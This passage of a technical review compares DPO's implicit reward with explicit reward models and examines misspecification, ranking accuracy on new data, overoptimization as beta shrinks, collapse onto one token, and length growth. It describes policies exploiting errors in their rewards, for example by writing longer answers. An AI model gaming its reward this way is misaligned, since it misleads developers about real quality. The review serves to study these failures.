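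A response's average win rate depends on which responses it is compared with. In Xing's example, G's win rate is high because G beats H easily. If H makes up less than about 26% of the compared responses, F has the higher average and the fitted order becomes correct. Changing the share of bad responses in the data can therefore change which of two good responses the policy prefers, even if the judges' preferences stay the same.

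IPO also depends on the sampling distribution, although it was designed to do without the Bradley-Terry model. Its optimal log ratio is proportional to the response's average win rate, up to a constant for each prompt. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some preferences with a consistent order, changing only the sampling distribution can move the best response to any rank except the last.

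Checking the triangle sums would not reveal every biased judge. Xing points out that a uniform preference for familiar formats or concise answers adds a constant to the score of every response with that trait, so the sums stay at zero.

### Changing the mix of pairs

Unlike the other explanations of reward hacking, misspecification implies that the direction of the error should change with the mix of comparisons, as it does for Best and Middle, even if the judge and the network stay fixed. Adding more pairs in the same proportions should not help. If the network could represent the judge's reward, a large enough dataset would lead to the same policy under every mix that covers all the responses, and that policy would reflect any bias the judge has.

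This could matter for a trait such as length, which a network can adjust easily. If a dataset contains many pairs in which the longer answer is better and few in which it is worse, a restricted network may learn to write longer answers everywhere. Giving more weight to the pairs in which the longer answer is worse should reduce or reverse this tendency.

A clean test would need plenty of data for every kind of pair, because changing the mix of pairs also changes how precisely each comparison is estimated. Gopalan and colleagues changed the mix only in the three-response example, and the GPT-2 experiments varied the networks instead. Chen and colleagues report that experiments on real preference data agree with their theory of sampling, but the theory assumes the policy can represent any distribution.

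The closest evidence from language models is the summarization experiment by Fisch and colleagues described earlier, in which DPO did worse than distillation when the training pairs favored short summaries more than the judge did. This result fits the prediction, but it may have another cause. Fisch and colleagues selected pairs by their outcome, which can change the observed odds within a pair as well as the mix of pairs. Changed odds would lead even a network that could represent the true reward to learn the wrong one.

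## How well the log ratio ranks new responses

After preference training, developers can use the implicit reward to compare two new responses by computing the log ratio for each and predicting that the one with the higher value is better. An explicit reward model also scores responses, and it can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The two methods then differ only in how they turn a response into a number. The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, which would be 50% for random guessing.

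### Accuracy on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit reward models from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each on one of three public preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations of base model and training set, accuracy on held-out pairs was 76.7% for the implicit reward and 76.6% for the explicit model. On the other datasets, the implicit reward averaged 63.5% and the explicit model 66.3%, with the explicit model ahead in all nine combinations by 1 to 5 points.

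In two narrower tests, Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts (from Reddit posts to news articles) or only the model that wrote the responses. The implicit reward did worse in both.

One exception was a Gemma-2B model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Its implicit reward scored 60.1% on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs about chat, safety and reasoning, while the explicit model scored 56.3%. After training on either of the other two datasets, the explicit model led by 6 or 7 points.

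### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the kinds of change separately. They trained both scorers on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback, starting from six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Both scorers fitted the training pairs almost perfectly. The researchers then tested them on 200 held-out pairs, on the same pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the responses, and on pairs about math and code. In a second experiment, they trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of right and wrong solutions to math problems.

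| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | RewardBench math | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
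| RewardMATH | RewardBench math | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards rely more than explicit reward models on surface cues, meaning the particular tokens in a response. The chat results support this less clearly than the averages suggest. Paraphrasing lowers the accuracy of both scorers by about 7 points, and translation lowers the explicit model's accuracy more than the implicit one's. The implicit reward is less accurate throughout, but the gap doesn't widen when the wording changes. Razin and colleagues answer that the held-out chat responses are already new wordings of familiar kinds of content. The math result is stronger evidence, because the implicit reward's accuracy fell from 97.2% to chance on a second set of math solutions, while the explicit model's stayed near 99%.

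The implicit reward often did better than the explicit model on unfamiliar subjects. After chat training, it averaged 72.0% on the math and code pairs, against 62.1% for the explicit model, though three quarters of that lead comes from RewardBench's math pairs. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for the lead open. Oddly, the implicit reward ranked those math pairs much better after training on chat than after training on math. During math training, it may have learned a wording pattern that separates right from wrong solutions in RewardMATH but not elsewhere.

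The gap of about 11 points on held-out chat is also larger than any that Lin and colleagues found on held-out pairs, where the explicit model led by at most 3 points. They trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs instead of 2,000, so more data from the same source seems to close much of the gap.

### Why the wording matters

The vector that a language model computes for a text, called its hidden representation, tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An explicit reward model computes the inner product of the vector for the prompt and response with one trained vector, the linear head. Suppose that training changes only the head. A step on a pair whose representations are $h_w$ and $h_l$ then changes the reward of any new response by

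$$\eta\, g\, \langle h_{\mathrm{new}},\, h_w - h_l \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the pair's weight in the loss. The tokens of the new response matter only through $h_{\mathrm{new}}$. If "sure" has nearly the same representation as "yes", and "never" nearly the same as "no", training on "yes" over "no" also raises "sure" over "never".

The implicit reward instead uses the model's output layer, which has a separate vector for every token. If training changes only these vectors, a training step that favors "yes" over "no" moves only the vectors for those two tokens. The probabilities of "sure" and "never" still change, because all the probabilities must sum to 1, but they change by the same factor. Their log ratios stay equal, so the implicit reward can't rank them.

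Razin and colleagues prove this for any training set of one-token responses that both scorers can fit. The implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate on tokens absent from training, however long training lasts. The explicit model eventually ranks a new pair correctly if the widest-margin boundary between the chosen and rejected training representations ranks it correctly.

In longer responses, each token of the training responses affects each token of the new response. If the model represents the two tokens' contexts similarly, the effect has the same sign as a coefficient that depends on whether the tokens match and how likely each is in the other's place. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 50%, "certainly" 40% and one other token 10%. For a training step that raises the probability of "yes", the coefficient is 0.42 for "yes" and −0.48 for "certainly". The two words are close substitutes,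 so much of the probability that "yes" gains comes from "certainly".

The theorem leaves out the changes to hidden representations that happen in real training. As the earlier example with "No" and "Never" showed, these changes can make similar tokens more or less likely together. Razin and colleagues therefore ran a small experiment in which they trained every parameter. The prompts were statements to agree or disagree with. The chosen responses, such as "A truthful reply is yes", expressed agreement, and the rejected ones, such as "My judgement: no", expressed disagreement. The explicit model and the implicit reward both ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. The researchers then replaced the responses with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit model still got every pair right, while the implicit reward got about 2% right.

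A score of 2% is far below chance, so the implicit reward had learned something that consistently favored the wrong response. Part of the reason may be the word "My", which began half of the rejected training responses and all of the agreeing paraphrases. If so, the test exaggerates how often paraphrasing would reverse a ranking in ordinary data, though it does so through the kind of surface cue that the theory predicts.

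The pattern stayed the same when Razin and colleagues dropped the reference model and scored responses by the policy's log-probability alone, so the comparison with the reference model is not the source of the problem. The pattern also held when they gave the explicit model the average representation over all the response's tokens instead of the last token's.

### Generating and verifying

Many problems are harder to solve than to check, which suggests a rival explanation. An explicit reward model only has to recognize good answers, but the implicit reward belongs to a policy that also writes answers, so it might seem that the policy must learn to produce good ones before it can rank them.

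Razin and colleagues prove that a policy whose log ratio ranks responses perfectly need not be much better than the reference model at generating correct ones. A perfect ranking requires only that every correct response have a higher log ratio than every incorrect one. If the implicit rewards of correct and incorrect responses differ by a margin of $\delta$, the total probability of correct responses need not grow by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that factor is about 2.7. If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the policy could solve it less than three times in a billion and still rank every correct response above every incorrect one.

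They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 1,000 networks of ten points each. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, even though the policy behind it produced no valid routes. The explicit model ranked 98.0% correctly.

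This shows that a policy can verify without being able to generate, at least on a task with a rigid format where wording plays no role. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may still make DPO's policies worse in other ways. Shi and colleagues used the two-token task described earlier to show that DPO needs more data than a reward model, but Razin and colleagues object that the task relies on unusual reward models and on an estimation method tailored to the true reward.

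### One ratio, two ways to extrapolate

Both scorers use logistic regression to estimate the log-odds between a pair and the same pair with the responses swapped, but their inputs differ. In the one-token case with fixed representations, the explicit model's input is $h_w - h_l$. The implicit reward's input is a table with one row per vocabulary token. It has $\beta$ times the prompt's vector in the chosen token's row, the negative of that in the rejected token's row, and zeros elsewhere. Two pairs with no tokens in common have inputs with an inner product of zero, so fitting one gives no information about the other.

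Where pairs are plentiful, the data determine the estimated ratio, and the two regressions can agree. Elsewhere the model class determines it, just as fitting a straight line to part of a curve determines the predictions for the rest. DPO's model class is an autoregressive language model, which multiplies the ratios for single tokens to get the ratio for a whole response. The same network is the policy that generates responses, so the model class also affects which unseen responses gain probability during training.

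Changing what the ratio has to predict can change how it extrapolates. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, trained scorers on right and wrong math solutions written by a model's own earlier version. When the scorers had to pick the best of several such solutions, DPO's implicit reward came within a point of an explicit model's average accuracy for all four base models. Gao and colleagues then asked the scorers to locate the first error in solutions with a different format. DPO now fell behind on three of the four, as these scores (F1, out of 100) show:

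| Base model | DPO | Explicit model | Log ratio trained on partial solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 27.8 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

The last column shows Gao and colleagues' own method. It keeps the log ratio but trains its average per token, at every point in a solution, to predict whether the final answer will be right. DPO constrains only the log ratio's total over a whole response, so many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit equally well. Gao and colleagues conclude that the log ratio is not inherently unsuitable as a score. But they tested single steps, so their results don't show that the same change would help with paraphrases of whole responses.

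A second result from 2026 favors explicit reward models. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses prompts that each call for one of four styles of answer, such as a terse legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers. Of two released models with the same 8-billion-parameter base, Tulu 3's explicit reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and its DPO policy ranked 55.4% correctly. On choosing the best of four answers, where guessing gives 25%, they scored 39.3% and 31.1%. The two models may have had different training data, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of models trained on identical pairs.

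### Using log ratios to label new pairs

Developers who want new preference pairs without paying people can let a scorer choose among a model's own responses. These responses can differ from the scorer's training data, and the implicit reward tends to be weaker when they do. Because better ranking accuracy doesn't reliably lead to a better policy, Lin and colleagues also compared the resulting policies. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO, sampled eight responses to each of a new set of prompts, and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward and to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

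Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, argue for using log ratios to annotate responses. They divide the probability a well-aligned model assigns to a response by the probability a weaker model from the same family assigns to it. They train neither model, and the ratio doesn't need to come from DPO. Across 221 pairs of models, RewardBench accuracy rose with the gap between the two models' scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. When the models were about equally good, accuracy was close to 50%.

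The plain ratio of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B model's probabilities to those of the same model before DPO scored 77.2 on RewardBench. The best explicit reward model of the same class, trained from another version of Mistral-7B, scored 80.4. Xu and colleagues then raised the ratio's score to 82.6 by adding written guidelines and examples for the relevant subject to the prompt. The DPO-trained model did no better than chance when asked directly which response was better. Comparing two models' probabilities can therefore reveal preferences that don't show up in the stronger model's direct answers.

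Xu and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO on labels from different scorers. ArmoRM is a strong explicit reward model.

| Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average length on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.9% | 22.3% | 1,899 |
| ArmoRM | 55.2% | 30.6% | 1,651 |
| Plain log ratio | 39.9% | 34.6% | 2,008 |
| Log ratio with guidelines | 40.7% | 37.4% | 2,229 |

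Labels from the log ratio led to large gains and a higher Arena-Hard score than labels from ArmoRM. But they also made answers longer, while ArmoRM's labels made them shorter and did far better on the test that adjusts for length. This fits the earlier result that a ratio between two models also rewards habits simply because they are more common in the stronger model's text.

These experiments don't contradict Lin and colleagues' results, because the scorers had different training data. A log ratio between two existing models is an easy source of labels when the models differ clearly in quality and the new prompts resemble what they were trained on. If there are enough preference pairs to train an explicit reward model, the evidence favors using it to label responses in new wordings. For an entirely new subject, Razin and colleagues' results give no reason to trust either scorer without checking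 a sample of its labels.

The implicit reward can also be used to select from labelled pairs, where a scoring error can't reverse a preference. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) keeps the 10% of pairs with the lowest margin, defined as the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Training on these pairs worked better than training on the full dataset in more than two thirds of the paper's comparisons. The selection includes pairs that the implicit reward ranks opposite to the label. Some of these will be labelling mistakes, but in others the log ratio reflects the wording and the label can correct it.

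## Overoptimization measured in direct preference training

When developers run DPO with a small $\beta$, the quality of the model's responses usually improves and then declines. Missing data, poor overlap and misspecification can each cause a decline, so developers can't identify the cause from the decline alone. They can learn more from how it varies with $\beta$, model size, training time and fresh comparisons.

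### The curve for explicit reward models

Researchers first measured this pattern in the older pipeline. Paying people to judge every checkpoint would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

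The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fits the gain over the initial policy:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ are constants fitted to the results. $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is not the training coefficient $\beta$, and most of these runs had no KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}} - 1}$. The whole gain is gone at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Best-of-$n$ sampling follows a simpler formula, $d(\alpha - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}} d)$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to 6 nats, and it then predicted the scores up to 10 nats.

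Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped. Policy size hardly mattered, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, a problem of missing coverage.

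### The same curve in direct training

Rafailov and colleagues ran the corresponding experiments for direct preference training in 2024. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained them for one epoch on preference pairs from the same task. They tested three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) with seven values of $\beta$ at each model size, for a total of 63 configurations. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset.

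For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Runs with a small $\beta$ usually did best after a quarter of the epoch, or about 23,000 pairs, and then got worse as the KL divergence kept rising. At the same $\beta$, the smallest model moved much further from its reference model, and its win rate started to fall almost immediately. The largest model's win rate declined less, and under IPO it declined little or not at all.

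Part of the reason IPO controls overoptimization better than DPO may be that, at the same $\beta$, it stops increasing the difference in log ratios much sooner. In the version that Rafailov and colleagues used, IPO's target for this difference is $1/\beta$, or 10 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. DPO's weight on a pair drops to about 1% of its starting value only when the difference reaches $5/\beta$, or 50 nats.

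Rafailov and colleagues also fitted Gao's curve for reinforcement learning to their results, with the win rate in place of the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which is nearly Gao's formula for best-of-$n$ sampling, fitted about as well. So the data show a hump but don't establish its exact shape. Gao's reinforcement learning curve also can't hold at very large distances, because it falls without limit and a win rate can't go below zero. With 256 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the evidence for the hump comes from the pattern across many runs.

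### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Most surprisingly, the measures that developers would normally watch during training were poor predictors of win rate. Rafailov and colleagues compared each checkpoint's win rate with its accuracy at ranking preference pairs by implicit reward. Under DPO and SLiC, the two had little or no correlation. Under IPO they had a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, the correlation disappeared. Training loss predicted win rate no better than ranking accuracy did.

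Rafailov and colleagues suggest an explanation that treats each token as a separate decision. In this view, the value of an unfinished response depends on all possible next tokens, including ones that never appear at that point in the data. It equals $\beta \log \sum \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{v/\beta}$, where $v$ is the value of continuing with a given token. Suppose three possible tokens have the reference probabilities and rewards of A, B and C in the earlier example. When $\beta$ is very large, the formula gives 0.70, the average reward under the reference model. It gives 1.03 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.84 at $\beta = 0.1$, which is close to the maximum of 2. When $\beta$ is small, a single overrated token can therefore raise the value of every unfinished response that leads to it, even if the policy ranks the observed pairs well. The experiments didn't test this interpretation separately.

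### Newer models and other judges

These experiments used small models, mostly on one task, with another model as the judge. Rafailov and colleagues found similar hump-shaped curves when they trained Gemma 2 2B with DPO and SLiC on a helpfulness and harmlessness dialogue dataset. That dataset may be difficult for such tests. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) could not get DPO to outperform the starting model on it and found that results varied widely between runs.

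A falling win rate might also only show that GPT-4, which judged the summaries, disagreed with the people who labelled the pairs. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, ruled this out by using the same gold reward model to label the pairs and judge the summaries. When they trained Llama 3.2 3B for two epochs at $\beta = 0.01$, DPO's performance still peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined as the KL divergence rose. Overoptimization can therefore occur even when the judge agrees with the labels.

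Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained the larger Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same kind of summaries for up to four epochs, with $\beta = 0.01$. GPT-4 compared the results with the starting model's summaries:

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
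| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Their own method, SquaredPO, replaces the log ratio $\log\rho$ in the DPO loss with $(\log\rho)/\rho$, which makes the implicit reward fall steeply when a response becomes less likely. To reach a margin of 1 at $\beta = 0.01$, DPO has to separate the two log ratios by 100 nats. If the chosen response keeps its probability, SquaredPO reaches the same margin by making the rejected one about 30 times less likely, a change of 3.4 nats. Its win rates are all within about a point of 50%, so it may be stable mainly because the policy hardly changes.

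DPO's best result is also only slightly above 50%, so the decline is clearer than the rise before it. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch under DPO, 99.6% lost more in each of the next three, compared with only 4.2% under SquaredPO.

### Training without a reference model

Çağatan and Akgün tested reinforcement learning without a reference model, using an explicit reward model on the same summarization task and with the same three sizes of Pythia. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. Before any adjustment for length, this bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform distribution over all texts as the reference, so it pulls the policy toward random text.

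At a learning rate that worked well with the usual KL penalty, all three models quickly overoptimized, regardless of the size of the bonus. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the smallest did about as well with no bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point, even though its KL divergence was similar to that of the other two. Each configuration ran only once, so the odd pattern across sizes may be chance.

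Reversing the sign of the bonus stopped the smallest model from overoptimizing at the higher learning rate, but no setting of the reversed bonus worked for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Çağatan and Akgün attribute the instability to the lack of a restoring force. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, while the entropy bonus grows as the policy assigns lower probability to its own response.

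They also show that SimPO, which works well on fixed preference pairs, follows from the same entropy objective once a length adjustment and a target margin are added. They hypothesize that the fixed data and the target margin partly substitute for the reference model, but their reinforcement learning experiments don't show how much a reference model contributes to DPO.

### Collapse onto a single token

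In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme failure. They trained Llama 2 7B on 5,383 ranked lists of responses about driving, using a loss that scores each response by its average log-probability per token. The model ranked the best response first in 99.5% of new lists, but when it generated text, it almost always ended up repeating the fragment "textt". Of the 17 base models they tried, 14 collapsed similarly, 12 of them onto a single token.

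Li and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift in the vectors from which the network computes its next-token probabilities. Training moved these vectors by almost the same amount in the same direction for chosen and rejected responses. In the four collapsing runs they examined, the shift lowered the log-probabilities of both by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the margin between them by less than 3. The loss depends only on the margin, so it did little to stop the shift, which is an example of the null-space problem described earlier. Eventually the shift raised one token's score above those of all sensible alternatives. Adding the shift to an untrained base model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not.

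Li and colleagues then compared several losses by training Llama 2 7B on preference pairs from UltraFeedback. They used a public reward model to compare each trained model's responses with those of the model before training. The third column gives the margin at which the loss almost stops pushing the two responses in a pair apart.

| Loss | Training budget | Margin, nats per token | Degenerate responses | Win rate |
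|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 99% | 26% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 3× | 42 | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 1× | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 3× | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

Adding a reference model did not prevent the collapse. DPO avoided it because its loss stopped pushing the policy much sooner. The per-token loss had a coefficient of 0.12, and responses averaged 182 tokens, so it pushed about as hard as DPO would with $\beta = 0.0007$. The collapse is therefore an extreme case of using a small $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, tripling the length of DPO training hardly changed the win rate.

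SimPO's win rate was low for a different reason, because its responses turned into strings of unrelated words, which the test for degenerate responses largely missed. When training started from a supervised fine-tuned model, SimPO won 63% of comparisons at the base budget but 34% at three times that budget.

Across 17 runs with UltraFeedback, models that ranked held-out pairs more accurately had lower win rates. The correlation was −0.78, and −0.79 with a second reward model. This is a stronger result than that of Rafailov and colleagues, who found no correlation. But the runs used different losses and some of them collapsed, so it doesn't follow that better ranking makes a model worse when the loss stays the same.

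### Comparing the causes

The table shows how well each cause accounts for the main observations. "Possible" means the cause is compatible with the observation but doesn't predict it.

| Observation | Missing coverage | Poor overlap | Misspecification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality falls more at small $\beta$ | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Ranking accuracy doesn't track quality | Expected | Expected | Possible |
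| Decline starts within the first epoch | Possible | Hard to explain | Possible |
| Smaller models decline sooner | Possible | Possible | Expected |
| Collapse despite near-perfect ranking | Expected | Possible | Hard to explain |
| Fresh comparisons help | Expected | Expected | Partly expected |

The effect of $\beta$ fits all three causes. A small $\beta$ magnifies errors about unseen responses, lets DPO push the log ratios further apart, and moves a misspecified policy further toward the wrong optimum. But a large $\beta$ doesn't always prevent overoptimization. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) construct a case with three responses, where the good one appears in many comparisons and a bad one appears in only one. If the bad response wins that comparison, DPO raises its probability too much at any $\beta$. They prove that this failure can occur with probability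 at least 10%, even though the policies in the example can't move far from the reference model.

Training time is more informative. During the first epoch, nearly every pair is new to the model, so it can't have memorized the labels. Each step should on average improve the fit to new pairs from the same source, but quality can start to fall after a quarter of the epoch. This counts against the version of the overlap problem in which DPO keeps widening the margin on each pair because the pair has only one label. That effect could still matter in later epochs, such as those in which DPO's win rate fell from 45.0% to 34.7% in Pipano and colleagues' experiment.

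The effect of model size is weak evidence for misspecification as a cause of overoptimization. In the older pipeline, which used a separate reward model and policy, a larger reward model reduced overoptimization but a larger policy did not. DPO uses one network as both, so larger models may overoptimize less because they represent the reward better. However, better guesses about responses missing from the data could also explain their advantage.

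The driving model's collapse is stronger evidence for missing coverage because the model ranked new lists almost perfectly. It could clearly represent the preferences in its data, but it assigned the wrong probabilities to text unlike any of the responses in those lists. This evidence comes from an unusually aggressive loss, though, and may not explain the milder decline under ordinary DPO.

If missing coverage is the main cause, comparisons of the policy's own responses should help more than additional pairs from the old source. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh data and training a new reward model in each of $k$ rounds. If the constants stay the same and the distances $d$ add up, the repeated rounds increase the gain at distance $d$ by $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\, d \log k$ and multiply the maximum gain by $k$. They expect this to hold only up to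 some number of rounds.

More data from the old source appears to help much less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit for any policy chosen on the basis of $M$ comparisons. It assumes that the rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution and that nobody uses the rewards to decide which responses to compare. Within a KL budget of $K$, the average gain in reward, in standard deviations, is at most

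$$\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is a suitable answer to a given prompt. With $p = 1$, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The KL divergence beyond which further movement can't raise this limit nearly doubles, from 7.1 to 13.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested how peak quality depends on $M$, using explicit reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest reward model, a line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$. A line in $\log M$ did almost as well as the best fit, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns to increasing $M$ clearly diminish.

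Some evidence counts against missing coverage as an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments by Tang and colleagues (2024) in which training on fresh samples also led to overoptimization, but less than training on fixed data. Tang and colleagues concluded that neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data convincingly explained the difference. However, data that cover a good policy well may still lack the responses that a policy drifts toward when it is trained on fixed data.

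Nguyen and colleagues tried to get some of the benefit of fresh samples from fixed data. They multiplied the loss on each pair by the capped product of the two responses' density ratios, so that pairs the current policy was more likely to produce counted more. At $\beta = 0.01$ this prevented the decline and held the KL divergence at about 30 nats, but reweighting can't provide labels for unseen responses. The weights also shrank as the responses in the data became less likely, so training gradually stopped. The method may therefore have worked because it acted like early stopping, which would be expected to prevent the decline whatever its cause.

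None of these experiments changed the mix of preference pairs while keeping the judge and the network the same, which would be the clearest test for misspecification.

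## Length and verbosity

The log ratio of a response is a sum with one term for each of its $|y|$ tokens:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

When the policy writes the response, each token's contribution to the log ratio is on average a KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, which is never negative. The log ratio therefore tends to rise with length. At an average of 0.02 nats per token, a 100-token response has a log ratio of about 2 and a 300-token response about 6, whatever their quality. When the reference model writes the response, the average contribution is the negative of a KL divergence, so the log ratio tends to fall with length.

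Among a policy's own responses, the longer ones usually have higher implicit rewards. This can happen even if training shortened its responses. Suppose the reference model stops after any given token with a probability of 0.5%, so its responses average 200 tokens, while the trained policy stops with a probability of 1%, so its responses average 100. Suppose also that the policy's choice of words adds an average of 0.02 nats per token to the log ratio. The policy is slightly less likely to continue after each token, which subtracts about 0.005 nats, so each token adds about 0.015 nats overall. Stopping adds $\log 2$, or 0.69. A 300-token response then has a log ratio of about 5.2, compared with about 2.2 for a 100-token response, and so gets a higher implicit reward.

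The correlation could cause verbosity if developers rewarded a policy for the log ratio of its own samples, as some methods in the next section do. DPO instead fits log ratios to fixed pairs of responses. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, those log ratios depend only on the judges' preferences. If the reward is also unrelated to length, the optimal policy's responses are as long as the reference model's.

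In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 32 solutions to one competition problem, all generated by Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning. They tracked the running total of the log ratio between this model and its base model, token by token. The total rose with length in all 32 solutions, and longer solutions tended to end with higher totals. Wrong solutions are usually longer than right ones, so Yang and colleagues consider the implicit reward unreliable for ranking them. That is a good reason not to rank solutions this way, but it isn't evidence that DPO causes verbosity, since this model wasn't trained with DPO.

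### Growth in response length

Better evidence comes from the length of the responses themselves. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on two human-labelled datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries of Reddit posts. In both datasets, the chosen responses are only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. After DPO, the models' responses were about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller $\beta$ made them longer still.

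Most of the growth in response length came early in training. In a dialogue run at $\beta = 0.1$, responses were almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point. Further training increased only the length and the KL divergence.

Park and colleagues also regressed the implicit reward on length. They found little or no correlation on responses from the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance on the policy's own responses. They conclude that the policy exploits errors in its implicit reward on responses outside the training data, much as policies exploit explicit reward models.

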